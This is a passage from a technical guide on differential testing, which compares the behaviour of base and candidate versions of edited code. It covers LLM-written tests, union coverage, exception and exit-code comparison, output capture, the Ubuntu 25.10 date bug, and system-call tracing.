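Language models can also write whole tests. Pradel's Testora gives a model the edit and prompts it to write ten tests of ordinary uses of the changed code and ten of corner cases. The tests call only public functions, whereas ChangeGuard runs code with invented input values. When the outputs differ but both versions raised an exception, Testora discards the test on the grounds that it probably misused the library. This filter would also discard a test that exposed the change from `ValueError` to `TypeError`.

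Haratian and colleagues had an agent write tests for 426 pull requests that resolved reported issues. A test counted only if it failed on the base version and passed on the candidate. The agent found such a test for 62.0% of the pull requests with GPT-4o and 89.9% with GPT-5-mini. Even with GPT-5-mini, it produced no suitable test for 43 pull requests, although there was a difference to find.

### Reaching private code through public functions

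An edit often changes a function that outside code isn't supposed to call. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the edit is in `_run_validator`, a private method of the data-validation library marshmallow. A test that called this method directly could give it values that the library's public functions never would, so the test should call a public function that ends up calling it.

DiffTestGen finds these entry points by building a call graph, a map of which functions call which. It starts at the changed private function and works backwards through the callers until it reaches public functions, which users may call. It finds the shortest path from each entry point to the changed function and keeps the five shortest of these paths. For `_run_validator`, one entry point is `validate`. The tool uses the project's documentation to decide which functions are public, or checks for a leading underscore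 in the name if the documentation doesn't cover the module. A language model then receives the edit and the entry points' import lines, signatures and descriptions, and writes 20 tests.

The tool runs each test on both versions in separate environments and compares the error types, or the outputs if neither run raised an error.

To judge whether the tests have reached enough of the edit, Hu and colleagues define union coverage:

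union coverage = (changed lines reached in old version + changed lines reached in new version) / (changed lines in old version + changed lines in new version)

Coverage counts only executable lines outside test files. It must include the base version because an edit can delete behaviour. In `export_report`, the edit replaces 14 lines of the base version's body with 7 new ones. A test with complete rows reaches all 7 new lines, so coverage of the candidate alone is 100%. In the base version, the same test reaches 11 of the 14 lines. It misses the two that warn about and skip an empty amount and the one that raises `ValueError`. Union coverage is therefore 18/21, or about 86%, and the three missed lines account for the lost warnings and the changed error.

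If the tests still miss some changed lines, DiffTestGen picks the earlier test that came closest to them, marks which source lines ran, and prompts the model for more tests. It stops when coverage reaches 100% or a round brings no improvement.

Hu and colleagues evaluated DiffTestGen on 463 pull requests from four Python projects. It exposed differences in 78.2% of them, with an average union coverage of 90.7%. These figures combine GPT-5-mini results on one set of pull requests with results from the older GPT-4o-mini on another. The first set was 439 pull requests from the Testora study, and DiffTestGen exposed differences in 350 of them (79.7%). The second set was 34 pull requests, ten of which were also in the first, and DiffTestGen exposed differences in 21. The rival tool ChaCo also exposed differences in 21, but its coverage was 52.0%, compared with 64.5% for DiffTestGen. When DiffTestGen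 used GPT-5-mini on the second set, it exposed differences in 28.

The larger set also shows which part of the method helped most. Every row below uses GPT-5-mini.

| Method | Pull requests with a difference (of 439) | Average union coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Testora | 251 | 77.1% |
| Testora with 100 initial tests requested instead of 20 | 277 | 80.7% |
| Testora plus coverage feedback | 261 | 80.7% |
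| Testora plus entry points | 330 | 85.8% |
| DiffTestGen (both additions) | 350 | 92.7% |

Telling the model how to reach the changed code helped far more than asking it for five times as many tests.

The 78.2% is not a detection rate, because nobody knows how many of the 463 pull requests changed behaviour. Testora, its larger variant and DiffTestGen all found nothing in 69 of the 439, many of which were refactorings, typing improvements or similar edits that may have had no visible effect.

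### Cutting out the changed region

A harness can also run only the changed region. *FuzzyFlow* (Schaad, Calotoiu and colleagues, 2023) does this for optimisations of scientific programs, where a single full run can take thousands of node hours.

To test an optimisation, FuzzyFlow represents the program as a dataflow graph, which shows the data that each operation reads and writes. It copies the operations that the optimisation changed into a small separate program, called a cutout. Data that these operations read becomes the cutout's input if earlier code may have written it or if it comes from outside the program. Data that they write becomes part of the result if later code may read it or if it outlasts the run, as a file does. FuzzyFlow then fills the input with random values, runs both versions of the cutout on it and compares the results. It also counts a crash or hang as a difference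 if only the new version crashes or hangs.

If the two versions agree on the cutout, they should also agree in the full program for the inputs tested, because the result includes everything the rest of the program could read. A disagreement on the cutout may not occur in the full program, because the random values may include some that the surrounding program never produces. FuzzyFlow reduces this risk by working out limits on those values from the code, such as the valid range of an array index.

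Comparing all the data written exposed a bug in an optimisation applied to a weather-forecasting program. The optimisation moved calculations to a graphics processor and copied whole arrays back, even when the calculation had filled only part of them, so the copy could overwrite good data with garbage. FuzzyFlow detected that 48 of 62 uses of the optimisation changed the program's results, each within one or two trials. An engineer had earlier spent more than 16 hours tracking down the same bug.

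Schaad and colleagues report testing a cutout up to 528 times faster than the full application. The figure comes from one loop in BERT, a language model. The full application took 12.1 seconds per run, while the cutout allowed 43.7 trials per second, or about 529 trials in the same 12.1 seconds. This compares the number of trials, not the time needed to find a bug. It may understate the gain, since each trial runs both versions of the cutout and the 12.1 seconds covers one run of the application. The speed-up depends on the changed region being small, and Schaad and colleagues acknowledge that a large restructuring can produce a cutout not much smaller than the program.

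The method also needs reliable information about what the code reads and writes. Schaad and colleagues judge that a syntax tree, the usual representation of source code, doesn't provide it. Library calls and user-supplied callbacks can have effects that even the dataflow graph omits, so FuzzyFlow can only warn about them. For ordinary Python, running the whole function in a restored environment is usually safer.

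### Runs that never reach the change

Hu and colleagues found that every test Testora generated for a one-line edit to an image-processing layer in Keras stopped with `ModuleNotFoundError`, because Testora failed to find the right import for the changed function. A harness that compared only the two records would find the same error in both and count each test as agreement, although the changed line never ran.

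If neither version executes any changed code and the records match, the harness must mark the run as inconclusive, not as a pass. If the records differ in such a run, the edit is probably not the cause, and the first things to check are whether the starting state was restored correctly and whether the program behaves the same way on repeated runs.

When the harness checks whether a run reached the changed code, it shouldn't count lines that ran only because Python imported the module. Importing a module executes its top-level lines, including the `def` line of every function. An edit to a configuration file has no lines to trace, so the run is inconclusive unless the harness can show that it used the changed setting.

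The candidate can't pass if all its runs are inconclusive. If only some changed lines are unreached, the harness should list them, as Haratian and colleagues' checking tool does for the agent that writes its tests. If the harness ran `export_report` only on complete rows, the list would contain the warning, the `continue` and the `raise`. Whoever supplies the next inputs can then see that the set needs a row with no amount and a row with text.

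## Comparing raised errors and exit status

The base version of `export_report` is supposed to fail on a row whose amount is text, so the harness can't treat every failed run as a bad result. It needs a rule for comparing errors.

### What to record when a run fails

A harness has to copy out the parts of an exception it needs and compare those, because comparing the exception objects directly doesn't work. In Python, `ValueError("bad amount") == ValueError("bad amount")` is false, because an exception normally equals only itself. Java behaves the same way, and rightly so according to a page in the Chromium source repository, because two exceptions with identical messages still represent two separate failures, and a fuller comparison would have to deal with stack traces, causes and suppressed exceptions.

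The error type should include its module, since two classes can share a short name. Before Python 3.11, `asyncio.TimeoutError` and the built-in `TimeoutError` were separate classes, so code that caught one didn't catch the other. In a discussion of doctest, which checks the examples in Python documentation, ncoghlan (2010) noted that a tester may want to check that an exception is `x.y.Exception` and not `a.b.Exception` while ignoring the details of the message.

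An exception may also carry arguments, such as the error number and file path in Python's `OSError`, which often change less than the message. In Node.js, an error's `code` changes only between major versions, but its message may change in any version. A Node.js error can also have a `cause`, the original error that the program caught before throwing a new one, and Python records such chains too. A stack trace helps someone investigate a difference, but almost any refactoring would alter it because it contains line numbers and function names.

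If nothing catches the exception, the program ends, and whatever started it receives an exit code. Python normally exits with 1 whether the uncaught error was a `ValueError` or a `TypeError`. The version-control system Mercurial, however, defines detailed exit codes of 30 for configuration errors, 150 for security errors and 250 when the user cancels, so changing the exception class there can change what a calling script does. The harness should compare the actual numbers, not just success and failure, because different nonzero codes can mean different things. The search tool `grep`, for example, returns 1 when it finds no match and 2 when an error occurs.

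The operating system can also stop a program with a signal, for instance after an invalid memory access. Python's `subprocess` module reports that signal as −11, but a shell reports it as 139, which a program can also return deliberately. Recording the signal separately from the exit code is safer.

To record exceptions from a single function, the harness calls the function inside a wrapper that catches them. In Python, the wrapper should catch `BaseException`, because `except Exception` misses the `SystemExit` that `sys.exit(0)` raises. Otherwise, a candidate that called `sys.exit(0)` on bad data would end the process with a successful exit code before the wrapper had recorded anything. The wrapper still can't catch `os._exit(0)`, which ends the process without raising an exception, so the harness should count a missing record as a failure, whatever the exit code.

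### Three levels of strictness

CrossHair's `diffbehavior` command has three settings for comparing exceptions: `ALL`, `SAME_TYPE` and `TYPE_AND_MESSAGE`.

`ALL` treats all exceptions as equivalent, so it reports a difference only if one version raises an exception and the other returns. In an example from CrossHair's documentation, a function originally returns `False` for any text it doesn't recognise. After an edit, it raises `ValueError('invalid ack')` for some of that text, and CrossHair finds an input that shows the change. Even this lenient setting can produce a false alarm. For example, the base version might call itself once for each level of a nested list and raise `RecursionError` on a very deep one. If the candidate uses a loop and returns the right answer, the harness reports a harmless difference.

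`SAME_TYPE` also detects a change from `ValueError` to `TypeError`. DiffTestGen compares errors at this level. An exact type comparison gives a false alarm if the candidate raises a more specific class that existing callers already handle. Python's `json.JSONDecodeError`, for instance, is a subclass of `ValueError`, so an `except ValueError` clause catches both.

`TYPE_AND_MESSAGE` can catch an error of the right type that arises for the wrong reason. The forum post *Asserting exact exception instances* describes usually checking messages for this purpose. Suppose a version of `export_report` replaced its type check with `float(amount)`. It would still raise `ValueError` on "n/a", but with the message "could not convert string to float: 'n/a'" instead of "bad amount in row 17". The new message is a clue to a larger change. This version would also accept the text "12.50", which the base version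 rejects.

The strictest setting also flags every harmless rewording. Debian's *README.md* for Scientist, a Ruby library that compares old and new code in a running application, explains how users can avoid this by replacing the default comparison of error classes and messages with their own rule. In its example, an `ArgumentError` that begins "Input has invalid characters" matches one that begins "Invalid characters in input". The rule checks only how each message begins, so it would miss a change in any later detail.

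Some tools are stricter still about failed runs. Hypothesis' *Integrations Reference* describes a function that writes a test to check that two Python functions return equal values. By default, the test doesn't accept matching errors, so an input that makes the base version raise an error could fail even when that version is compared with itself. Hypothesis' *Ghostwriting tests for you* describes the `allow_same_errors` option, which makes the test accept errors of the same type. The Hypothesis command line also has an `--except` option, which makes the test discard inputs that raise a named exception. Naming `ValueError` would discard the row with "n/a", the input that reveals change (a).

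### Change (a) and a caller that catches ValueError

Suppose a nightly program writes several reports and skips any that contain bad data:

```python
skipped = []
for name, rows in reports.items():
    try:
        export_report(rows, name + ".csv")
    except ValueError:
        skipped.append(name)
```

With the base version, the program adds a report containing "n/a" to the skipped list and continues the loop. The candidate raises a `TypeError` that the `except` clause doesn't catch, so the program stops without writing the remaining reports.

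The table compares this candidate with two others that an agent might produce. One catches the `TypeError` and raises a `ValueError` with a new message. The other writes 0.00 in place of the bad amount.

| Candidate's result on "n/a" | `ALL` | `SAME_TYPE` | `TYPE_AND_MESSAGE` | Effect on the nightly program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `TypeError`: "must be real number, not str" | match | difference | difference | stops at this report |
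| `ValueError`: "invalid amount" | match | match | difference | skips the report, as before |
| returns a row count | difference | difference | difference | keeps a report with a false figure |

Only `SAME_TYPE` gives the right result for this caller in all three cases. `ALL` misses the crash, and `TYPE_AND_MESSAGE` rejects a version that works for the caller.

A test of the whole nightly program would also expose change (a), because the program's exit code would go from 0 to 1. But if the program caught every exception and carried on, its exit code would be 0 with either version.

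### The same error at a different moment

The original version checks every row before it opens a file. The following version writes each row as soon as it has checked it, which avoids storing all the lines in memory:

```python
def export_report(rows, path):                # streaming version
    count = 0
    with open(path, "w") as out:
        for row in sorted(rows, key=itemgetter("id")):
            amount = row["amount"]
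            if amount is None:
                print(f"skipped row {row['id']}", file=sys.stderr)
                continue
            if not isinstance(amount, (int, float)):
                raise ValueError(f"bad amount in row {row['id']}")
            out.write(f"{row['id']},{amount:.2f}\n")
            count += 1
    return count
```

Suppose a valid report already exists at `path`, and the new data has 1,000 rows with "n/a" in row 601. Both versions raise `ValueError` with the message "bad amount in row 601", so they match at all three levels. But the base version raises the error before changing the file, while the streaming version raises it after erasing the old report and writing 600 rows of the new one. The nightly program catches the error and skips the report, so with the streaming version, anyone who opens the file finds an incomplete report.

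The harness must therefore compare files, arguments and any other state that outlasts the call, even when both runs fail with the same error. For example, the earlier candidate sorts the caller's list before the formatting fails, so a caller that catches the `TypeError` is left with a reordered list.

The timing of an error matters most when the caller retries. A retry is safe if a payment function raises an error before charging the customer, but it may charge them twice if the function raises the same error afterward.

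A candidate can also move an error earlier, for example by checking all its data before changing anything. This often makes a failure easier to recover from, and a one-directional rule for leftover files would allow it. But failing earlier can also lose useful partial work. Suppose a program sends messages one by one, fails at the 601st, and resumes from there on the next run. A candidate that checked everything first would send none of the first 600.

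### Competing errors, subclasses and accidental crashes

An input can contain two faults, and an edit may change which one the program finds first. Suppose a row's amount is text and the destination directory doesn't exist. The base version raises `ValueError` because it checks the rows first. The streaming version tries to open the file first and raises `FileNotFoundError`. Each error describes a real fault, but the nightly program catches only `ValueError`.

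If the documentation does not specify the order of the checks and the callers handle both errors, the harness can run the base version on two more inputs, each with one of the faults, and accept either resulting error on the input that has both. This is unsafe if the order protects something. For example, a document server that checks permissions first returns "permission denied" for every private address a stranger tries. If it looked for the document first, it would return "not found" for addresses with no document and so reveal which private documents exist.

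Accepting subclasses would remove some false alarms from an exact type comparison. The rule would be that the candidate's error must have the same type as the base version's, or be a subclass of it. It has to be one-directional, because a caller that catches only `JSONDecodeError` would miss a plain `ValueError`. Even then, a subclass can change what a caller does:

```python
try:
    load(path)
except FileNotFoundError:
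    create_empty(path)
except OSError:
    alert_operator()
```

`FileNotFoundError` is a subclass of `OSError`. If `load` used to raise a plain `OSError` and now raises the subclass, the caller creates an empty file instead of alerting anyone. A maintainer who can see every caller can check whether any of them handle the two errors differently, but the maintainer of a public library can't.

Some inputs make the base version fail by accident. If a test passes `None` instead of a list of rows, the base version raises `TypeError` because it can't loop over `None`, while the candidate raises `AttributeError` because `None` has no `sort` method. The programmer didn't choose either error. The function's description doesn't allow `None`, so the comparison should leave this input out.

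The declared set of inputs is a better guide to which failures matter than whether an error came from a `raise` statement. Gröninger and colleagues use a similar check to separate intended exceptions from accidental ones. But ignoring a run whenever either version's error looked accidental would hide change (a), because the candidate's `TypeError` comes from Python's formatting code. Checking only the base version's error avoids that mistake, but callers can also rely on errors that have no `raise` statement of their own. For example, a function that looks up a setting with `settings[name]` raises `KeyError` when the name is missing, and its callers may well catch it.

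### Messages that change between runs

Error messages need some normalisation before they are compared, even if the comparison is used only for reports. A test on MetaCPAN, a site for Perl packages, includes the message "Default case must be a CODE ref, not ARRAY(0x14f6fc8)". The last part contains the array's memory address, which may differ between runs. The addresses match in that test because it builds the expected message from the same array in the same process, which a harness that runs two processes can't do.

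It can replace each distinct address with a numbered placeholder, such as `ADDR1` or `ADDR2`. Using the same placeholder for all addresses would lose information, because a message that mentions one object twice would look the same as one that mentions two different objects.

Libraries can also word the same error differently. fanquake (2020), in *fuzz*, reported that one C++ standard library described an input or output failure as "iostream error" and another as "unspecified iostream_category error", which broke a check in Bitcoin Core's tests. Running both versions from the same image avoids most such differences, unless the edit itself replaces the library. If a message includes the project's own version number, the harness can replace that exact string and leave other numbers unchanged.

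### When one version times out

A timeout shows only that a program hadn't finished by a certain moment. Its meaning depends on which version was still running.

If the base version finishes within the time limit and the candidate doesn't, the harness should fail the candidate, provided the limit was generous. For a base version that takes 2 seconds, a limit of 20 seconds leaves room for ordinary variation. If the base version times out, the harness has no reference result, so it should run the base version again with a longer limit or mark the input as inconclusive. Two timeouts are also inconclusive, because one version might have finished a second later with the wrong answer.

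The limit should use elapsed time, because a program stuck waiting for a lock uses almost no processor time and might never reach a limit on processor time. Recording both elapsed and processor time, as Scientist does, is still useful because it helps distinguish a slow calculation from a long wait.

Scientist doesn't protect an application from a candidate that times out. According to Debian's copy of its documentation, that would probably require a background job, and the added complexity would outweigh the benefit. A test harness that runs each version in its own process can stop that process and any others it started. On Linux it would normally use signal 9, which the system also uses when memory runs out, so the harness needs to record which signals it sent or it could report a memory failure as a timeout. The distinction is useful if a candidate gained its speed by storing more data,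 because it may then run out of memory under a limit that the base version can meet.

### A default for errors

The worked table for `export_report` requires an exact match on the exception type and only reports changes in wording. This is also the best default for other functions with unknown callers, because the type determines which `except` clause runs. Codes that callers can test, such as error numbers, should also match exactly, as should the exit code and any terminating signal when the test covers a whole program. The harness can simply report changes to an exception's cause, unless the documentation guarantees that cause or a known caller reads it.

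This default would miss the version that calls `float(amount)` if "n/a" were the only text amount in the tests. Comparing messages would flag that version, but it would also reject every candidate that harmlessly rewords an error message. Adding "12.50" to the inputs works better, because the base version raises an error on it and the faulty version returns.

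## Comparing standard output and standard error

A program can finish without an error and still print the wrong thing. It normally writes its results to standard output, and its warnings, progress reports and error messages to standard error. It writes to these streams through file descriptors 1 and 2. A file descriptor is a number the operating system uses to identify one of the program's open files, pipes or terminals.

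### Where to capture the text

In Python, the easiest place to capture output is inside the runtime. `contextlib.redirect_stderr` temporarily replaces `sys.stderr`, the object that `print(..., file=sys.stderr)` writes to, with one that keeps the text in memory. This captures the warnings from the base version of `export_report`. It misses output from C code and child processes, which write directly to file descriptor 2, and from any logger that saved the original `sys.stderr` when it was set up.

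Moving a loop into C is a common way to speed up Python, so a harness for code-improvement agents will run into this gap. If a candidate does this and its C code prints the same warnings as before, the harness records warnings only from the base version and raises a false alarm. If both versions already use C code and the edit silences its warnings, the harness records no warnings from either version and misses the change.

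Capturing output at the file descriptor avoids both errors. The harness points descriptors 1 and 2 at files or pipes before it starts the program, and any child processes inherit them. If it redirects them around a single call in a running process, it has to flush the output buffers before and after the call, because text from one call can otherwise end up in the record of the next.

If the harness captures standard output and standard error through separate pipes, it must read both at once. A pipe on Linux usually holds 64 KiB. If the program fills the standard error pipe while the harness is waiting for standard output to end, the program and the harness wait for each other until the timeout.

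### Buffers, pipes and terminals

Programs usually collect output in a buffer and write it in batches, so text missing from the end of captured output after a crash or timeout is weak evidence that a message changed. Python writes standard output line by line to a terminal, but in blocks of several kilobytes to a pipe or file. A normal exit writes out whatever is left in the buffer, but a fatal signal doesn't. A program that prints "step 3 done" and then crashes in C code may therefore leave the captured output empty, although the line would have appeared on a terminal.

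Comparing output only after the program ends doesn't reveal when the text arrived. If a candidate drops `flush=True` from the calls that print its status lines, the complete text stays the same, but a program reading those lines through a pipe receives them late.

Many programs also check whether they are writing to a terminal. `ls` lists files in columns on a terminal and one per line through a pipe, and other tools use colour only on a terminal. A harness that uses pipes never tests the terminal behaviour. Pipes are a reasonable default for programs that scripts call, but some runs of an interactive tool should use a pseudo-terminal, which the program can't distinguish from a real one.

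A harness that captures output through a working pipe also doesn't test what happens when writing fails. One reader in LWN's *Comments on "Date bug affects Ubuntu 25.10 automatic updates"* (2025) gives the example of GNU's `true`, a command whose purpose is to succeed, which exits with status 1 if it can't write its help text because the output device is full. On Linux, a harness can test this by sending standard output to `/dev/full`, a device that rejects every write.

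Capturing standard output and standard error separately loses the order of messages across the two streams. Suppose the base version prints "uploading a.csv" on standard output, "retrying" on standard error, and then "uploading b.csv" on standard output. If a candidate prints "retrying" last, the message seems to refer to b.csv instead of a.csv, but comparing each stream separately shows no difference.

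Sending both streams to one file records the order in which their output arrives. The GNU test *date-debug.sh* does this and compares the whole file exactly, including debugging text. In Python, the combined file may hide a change in order, because Python buffers standard output but writes the warning immediately, so "retrying" comes first with either version. Running both versions with `python -u`, which turns off this buffering, restores the order. A combined file also hides the change when a candidate moves its warnings to standard output, where they would corrupt data that another program reads. It is safer to capture the streams separately and add a combined run only where the order matters.

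### What each comparison rule can hide

The strictest rule compares the two streams byte by byte. It catches changes that a person reading the output would overlook, such as blanks at the ends of lines, which *Head to Head Testing* (Zeil, 2013) calls "invisible". This works only if the harness compares the raw bytes. In text mode, Python's `subprocess` module converts Windows line endings to Unix ones, which hides an edit that adds a carriage return to every line. A shell script that reads the setting "prod" from one of those lines would get a value with a carriage return at the end.

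Byte equality is too strict for a program whose parallel workers finish in a different order each time. Rerun, a data-visualisation tool, has an option to ignore order when comparing recordings, because many of its internal steps run asynchronously. A harness can do the same for text by comparing the lines in any order. It should at least count how often each line occurs, because comparing the lines as a set would miss a change in the number of duplicates. Even with counts, this comparison would pass a version of `sort` that ignored `-r`, the option for reverse order, because the lines are the same. If each line names its worker, the harness can check the order of each worker's lines and ignore the order between workers.

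For JSON, a common text format for structured data, the harness can parse both outputs and compare the resulting objects, which removes differences in spacing and key order. In Python, this can also remove a difference in type:

```python
json.loads('{"paid": true}') == json.loads('{"paid": 1}')   # True
```

A client that accepts only a true-or-false value would reject the second version. Parsing also hides a change from one record per line to an indented layout, which breaks any script that reads a line at a time. Dates have the same problem. An entry in the issue tracker of uutils, a Rust rewrite of the basic GNU commands, reports that one date format gives `6/15/24` where GNU gives `06/15/24` (uutils' *date* (2026)). A harness that parsed both as dates would miss this difference, which matters to a program that reads fixed columns.

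A numeric tolerance allows for rounding. It can be absolute, such as 0.01, or relative to the size of the number, but a relative tolerance allows large differences when the number is large. *Incorrect seconds value from "date +%s"* (Lelegard, 2025) reports that the Rust `date` was an hour off when it converted a time in June 2020 to seconds since 1970, printing 1592020800 instead of 1592017200. A relative tolerance of 0.00001, the default in NumPy's `allclose` function, would miss this error because it allows a difference of about 15,920 seconds, or more than four hours. The harness should use tolerances for measurements and calculated quantities, and compare times, identifiers and counts exactly.

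Masking is normalisation with placeholders. In the tests for Cargo, Rust's build tool, `[ROOT]` stands for the test directory and `[..]` for any text within a line, according to Rust's *Module compare*. If the program reports saving the file in `[ROOT]/cache`, a test that expects `[ROOT]/out.csv` fails, but one that expects `[..]/out.csv` passes. Cargo's tests also convert backslashes to forward slashes so that Windows paths match, which would hide an edit that printed `/t` where a search pattern needs `\t`.

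Masking every timestamp is just as risky, because in some programs the time is the result.

### When standard error is binding

The new version's standard output usually has to match the old version's because other programs read it. Standard error mixes messages that people and programs rely on with messages that nobody will miss, so testers have to decide for each kind of message whether it must match.

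A compiler's error messages are part of the product. The Rust compiler's tests compare standard error with an approved file, and trybuild, a test tool for Rust libraries, checks that compiler errors stay user-friendly. Scripts can also depend on the wording. Some search the error output of `date` for "No such file" to tell GNU's version from others, so rewording that message would make them take the wrong branch. In these cases, the harness should compare at least the part of the message that people or scripts use.

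Differences in progress bars should be reported but not counted as failures. A bar that redraws itself ten times a second produces less text when the program runs faster, so an exact comparison would fail a candidate for making the program faster. The same treatment suits debug logs that describe internal steps, and messages that the developers already know to differ. Aztec's *fuzzer_comparison_helper.cpp*, which compares results from different simulators of a blockchain's virtual machine, leaves out the message given when execution halts, because that message is known to differ.

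Standard error can be worth comparing because a warning may be the only sign that a program skipped some of its data, as in `export_report`. New messages can also be a nuisance, because cron, the Unix job scheduler, normally emails a job's owner anything the job prints on either stream. If the program labels its messages by severity, the harness can fail a candidate for differences in warnings and only report differences in debug lines. A candidate that relabelled a warning as a debug message would still fail, because the warning would be missing from its recorded warnings.

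### The uutils fuzzers and the date fault

The uutils project aims to reproduce the GNU commands in Rust, so its tests treat the GNU version as the base and the Rust version as the candidate. Its fuzzing library, described in *uufuzz 0.2.2*, gives both versions the same arguments and input and compares their standard output, standard error and exit codes. It runs the GNU command with the locale setting `LC_ALL=C`, which keeps the user's language and sorting conventions from affecting the result. *Crate uufuzz* also lists a function that replaces the name of the fuzzer's own program file, which might otherwise appear in error messages.

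The uutils fuzzer *fuzz_sort.rs* runs each test of `sort` with one to five random arguments, such as `-r`, `-n` for numerical order, or a made-up file name, and ten random lines of input. A flag in the comparison call determines whether different text on standard error fails the test. The flag is off in this fuzzer, though the library's example for `echo` turns it on. That seems sensible for `sort`, since made-up file names will often produce a missing-file error, whose wording matters less than the order of the lines. However, the fuzzer could also pass a version that dropped the message, provided the exit code stayed the same.

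Ubuntu 25.10, released in October 2025, used the Rust version of `date`. The command `date -r FILE` should print the file's last modification time, but the Rust version printed the current time. In the bug report quoted by Rainer-Harbach (2025), in *[Ubuntu 25.10 Questing] rust coreutils "date -r file" returns a wrong date*, the example file was last modified on 8 September. On 16 October, GNU's `date` printed the September date for that file, and the Rust version printed the October date.

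Ubuntu's daily update script used this command to find the age of a file that marked the last upgrade. Rainer-Harbach explained that the age always came out as zero, so automatic upgrades never ran. Klode (2025) confirmed in Ubuntu's announcement, *Enabling updates on Ubuntu 25.10 systems*, that some desktops, servers, cloud deployments and container images had been unable to check for updates automatically. Version `0.2.2-0ubuntu2.1` of the package fixed the fault.

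A reader in LWN's discussion who examined the code change found that the program accepted `-r` but ignored it, so it gave no error. The reader thought an error would have exposed the gap much sooner. An earlier incompatibility supports this. The Rust `date` had rejected a calculation in Ubuntu's update notifier with the message "invalid date", and Launchpad's *date* (2025) shows that Ubuntu released a fix on 16 September, before the new system came out.

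A simple differential test would have caught the fault by running `date -r` with both versions on an old file, in the same time zone and locale, and comparing standard output exactly. Ubuntu's test plan for the fix makes essentially this comparison. The file has to be old because one created just before the run has a modification time that is almost the current time, so both versions may print the same second. Masking timestamps would hide the fault whatever the file's age.

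Running `date -r` on a missing file would have exposed the fault without comparing any dates. GNU's `date` reports an error and exits with 1, whereas a version that ignores `-r` should print the current time and exit with 0. This kind of difference caused a problem in testssl.sh, a script that checks a server's encryption. The script identified the installed `date` partly by whether `date -r @735275209` succeeded, and the switch to the Rust commands changed the result, according to the project's *Fix date for Ubuntu >= 25.10 (3.2)*.

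In uutils 0.7.0, a later release than the one Ubuntu shipped, the `date` fuzzer *fuzz_date.rs* runs only the Rust version and discards the result, so it could have found a crash but not a wrong date. GNU's own test suite may not have covered `date -r` either. The test in the Free Software Foundation's *reference.sh* (2025) uses 23 October 2025, the day of Ubuntu's announcement, as its sample date, which suggests that somebody wrote it in response. It gives two files modification times an hour apart and checks that `date -r` prints an earlier time for the older one. It also checks that the command exits with 1 if the file is missing.

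### The missing warnings in export_report

For the warnings that change (b) removes, the worked table requires a match only on the row identifiers. A short function can extract them from the captured text:

```python
def warned_rows(stderr_text):
    return re.findall(r"\brow (\d+)\b", stderr_text)
```

Suppose rows 17, 212 and 640 have no amount. The base version prints "skipped row 17" and a similar line for the other two, so the function returns the three identifiers in order. The table compares this rule with byte equality and with a mask that replaces every number.

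| Candidate's standard error | Byte equality | Numbers masked | Row identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | difference | difference | difference |
| "row 17 has no amount", and so on | difference | difference | match |
| "skipped row 16", "skipped row 211", "skipped row 639" | difference | match | difference |
| "skipped 3 rows" | difference | difference | difference |

The third candidate counts rows from zero and prints their positions instead of their identifiers, so anyone looking for the missing amounts would check the wrong rows. Masked comparison misses this error, while byte equality rejects the second candidate for a harmless rewording. Extracting the identifiers gives verdicts that match the maintainers' table in all four cases.

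The pattern rejects "skipped 17" because the word "row" is missing, so the agent needs to know the required form. It also accepts "row 17 exported as 0.00", which means something different, but the harness would catch that candidate by comparing the finished report.

The rule needs at least one input that calls the function twice in the same process. An agent might replace `print` with Python's `warnings.warn`, which by default shows a repeated message from the same line of code only once. If row 17 were missing its amount in two successive reports, the second report would produce no warning about it, and a harness that made one call per process would not detect the problem.

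## Comparing system calls

Change (c), the missing temporary file and rename, shows up in the two versions' system calls, which are the requests they make to the operating system. Comparing output streams can't reveal it because `export_report` prints nothing about how it replaces the old report.

For each of these requests, the processor switches to a privileged mode, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, checks the request and carries it out, as Kejstová, Ročkai and Barnat (2018) explain in *From Model Checking to Runtime Verification and Back*. Programmers usually call library functions, each of which may make many system calls or none. The base version of `export_report` makes one system call for every line it writes, because it opens its file with `buffering=1`.

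### Ways to record the calls

On Linux, the usual tool is `strace`, which uses the ptrace debugging interface. The kernel pauses the program at the start and end of each call while `strace` reads the arguments and the result. In *Inspection of I/O Operations from System Call Traces using Directly-Follows-Graph*, Sankaran, Zhukov and colleagues (2024) use several options that a harness would also need: `-f` follows child processes, `-e` selects the calls to record, and `-y` shows which file each descriptor refers to. By default, `strace` cuts text arguments to 32 characters, so a harness that compares the data a program writes has to raise that limit.

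Pausing at every call slows down a program that makes many of them. Linux can run a small seccomp-BPF filter inside the kernel so that only selected calls pause the program. With eBPF, a newer kernel feature, the harness loads small programs into the kernel that copy the details of each call into a buffer without pausing the traced program. Tracing with eBPF normally requires administrator rights, and the harness loses records if the buffer overflows. A lost record of a rename looks the same as a rename that never happened, so the harness should mark any run with lost records as inconclusive.

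Another method rewrites the program's machine code so that each system call instruction jumps to recording code. This avoids most of the pauses, but Jacobs, Gülmez and colleagues warn in *System Call Interposition Without Compromise* that the tool may miss some of these instructions. The recording code also shares memory with the program. According to *dMVX* (2020), a recorder inside the program is faster, but the operating system protects one that runs as a separate process. A grading gate should run the recorder as a separate process, because the code under test comes from an agent that benefits from passing.

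Python can also report some operations through audit events. The interpreter calls a registered function before opening or renaming a file, starting a process or connecting to a network address. CrossHair uses these events to detect side effects. Its `--unblock` option allows a chosen event and can limit it to particular arguments. For example, `subprocess.Popen:echo` lets the code start `echo` but no other program.

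For `export_report`, the audit events show the base version opening a temporary file and renaming it, while the candidate opens the report and the index directly. The events don't include individual writes, so merging the writes causes no false alarm, but they also omit system calls made by C code and anything a child process does after it starts. Each event is recorded before its operation runs, so it doesn't show whether the operation succeeded.

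### What a trace leaves out

A program can map a file into memory and then edit it without making a system call for each change. A trace contains the call that created the mapping but not the edits. Varan, a system for running several versions of a program at once, can't intercept these writes, so it allows programs to map files only for reading (Hosek and Cadar, 2015, *VARAN the Unbelievable*). A test harness can allow writable shared mappings and compare the file's contents when the trace contains one.

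Linux's io_uring interface creates a similar gap. A program places requests in a queue that it shares with the kernel, and a single system call can submit hundreds of them. In one mode, a kernel thread polls the queue, so the program may not need to make a system call. `strace` doesn't show the queued requests, so a candidate that moves its file writes to io_uring for speed appears to have stopped writing, and a new network connection could go unnoticed. The harness can record these operations deeper in the kernel, or forbid io_uring in both runs. If io_uring is forbidden, some programs fall back to ordinary system calls, but the harness is then no longer testing the code that will run in production.

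A program's system call trace may also miss work done by other services. For example, a database client sends a query over a network connection, and a separate server changes the data on disk. The client's trace contains the query but not the change. Two differently worded queries can have the same effect, so comparing the database contents is a better way to detect a difference in behavior than comparing the queries.

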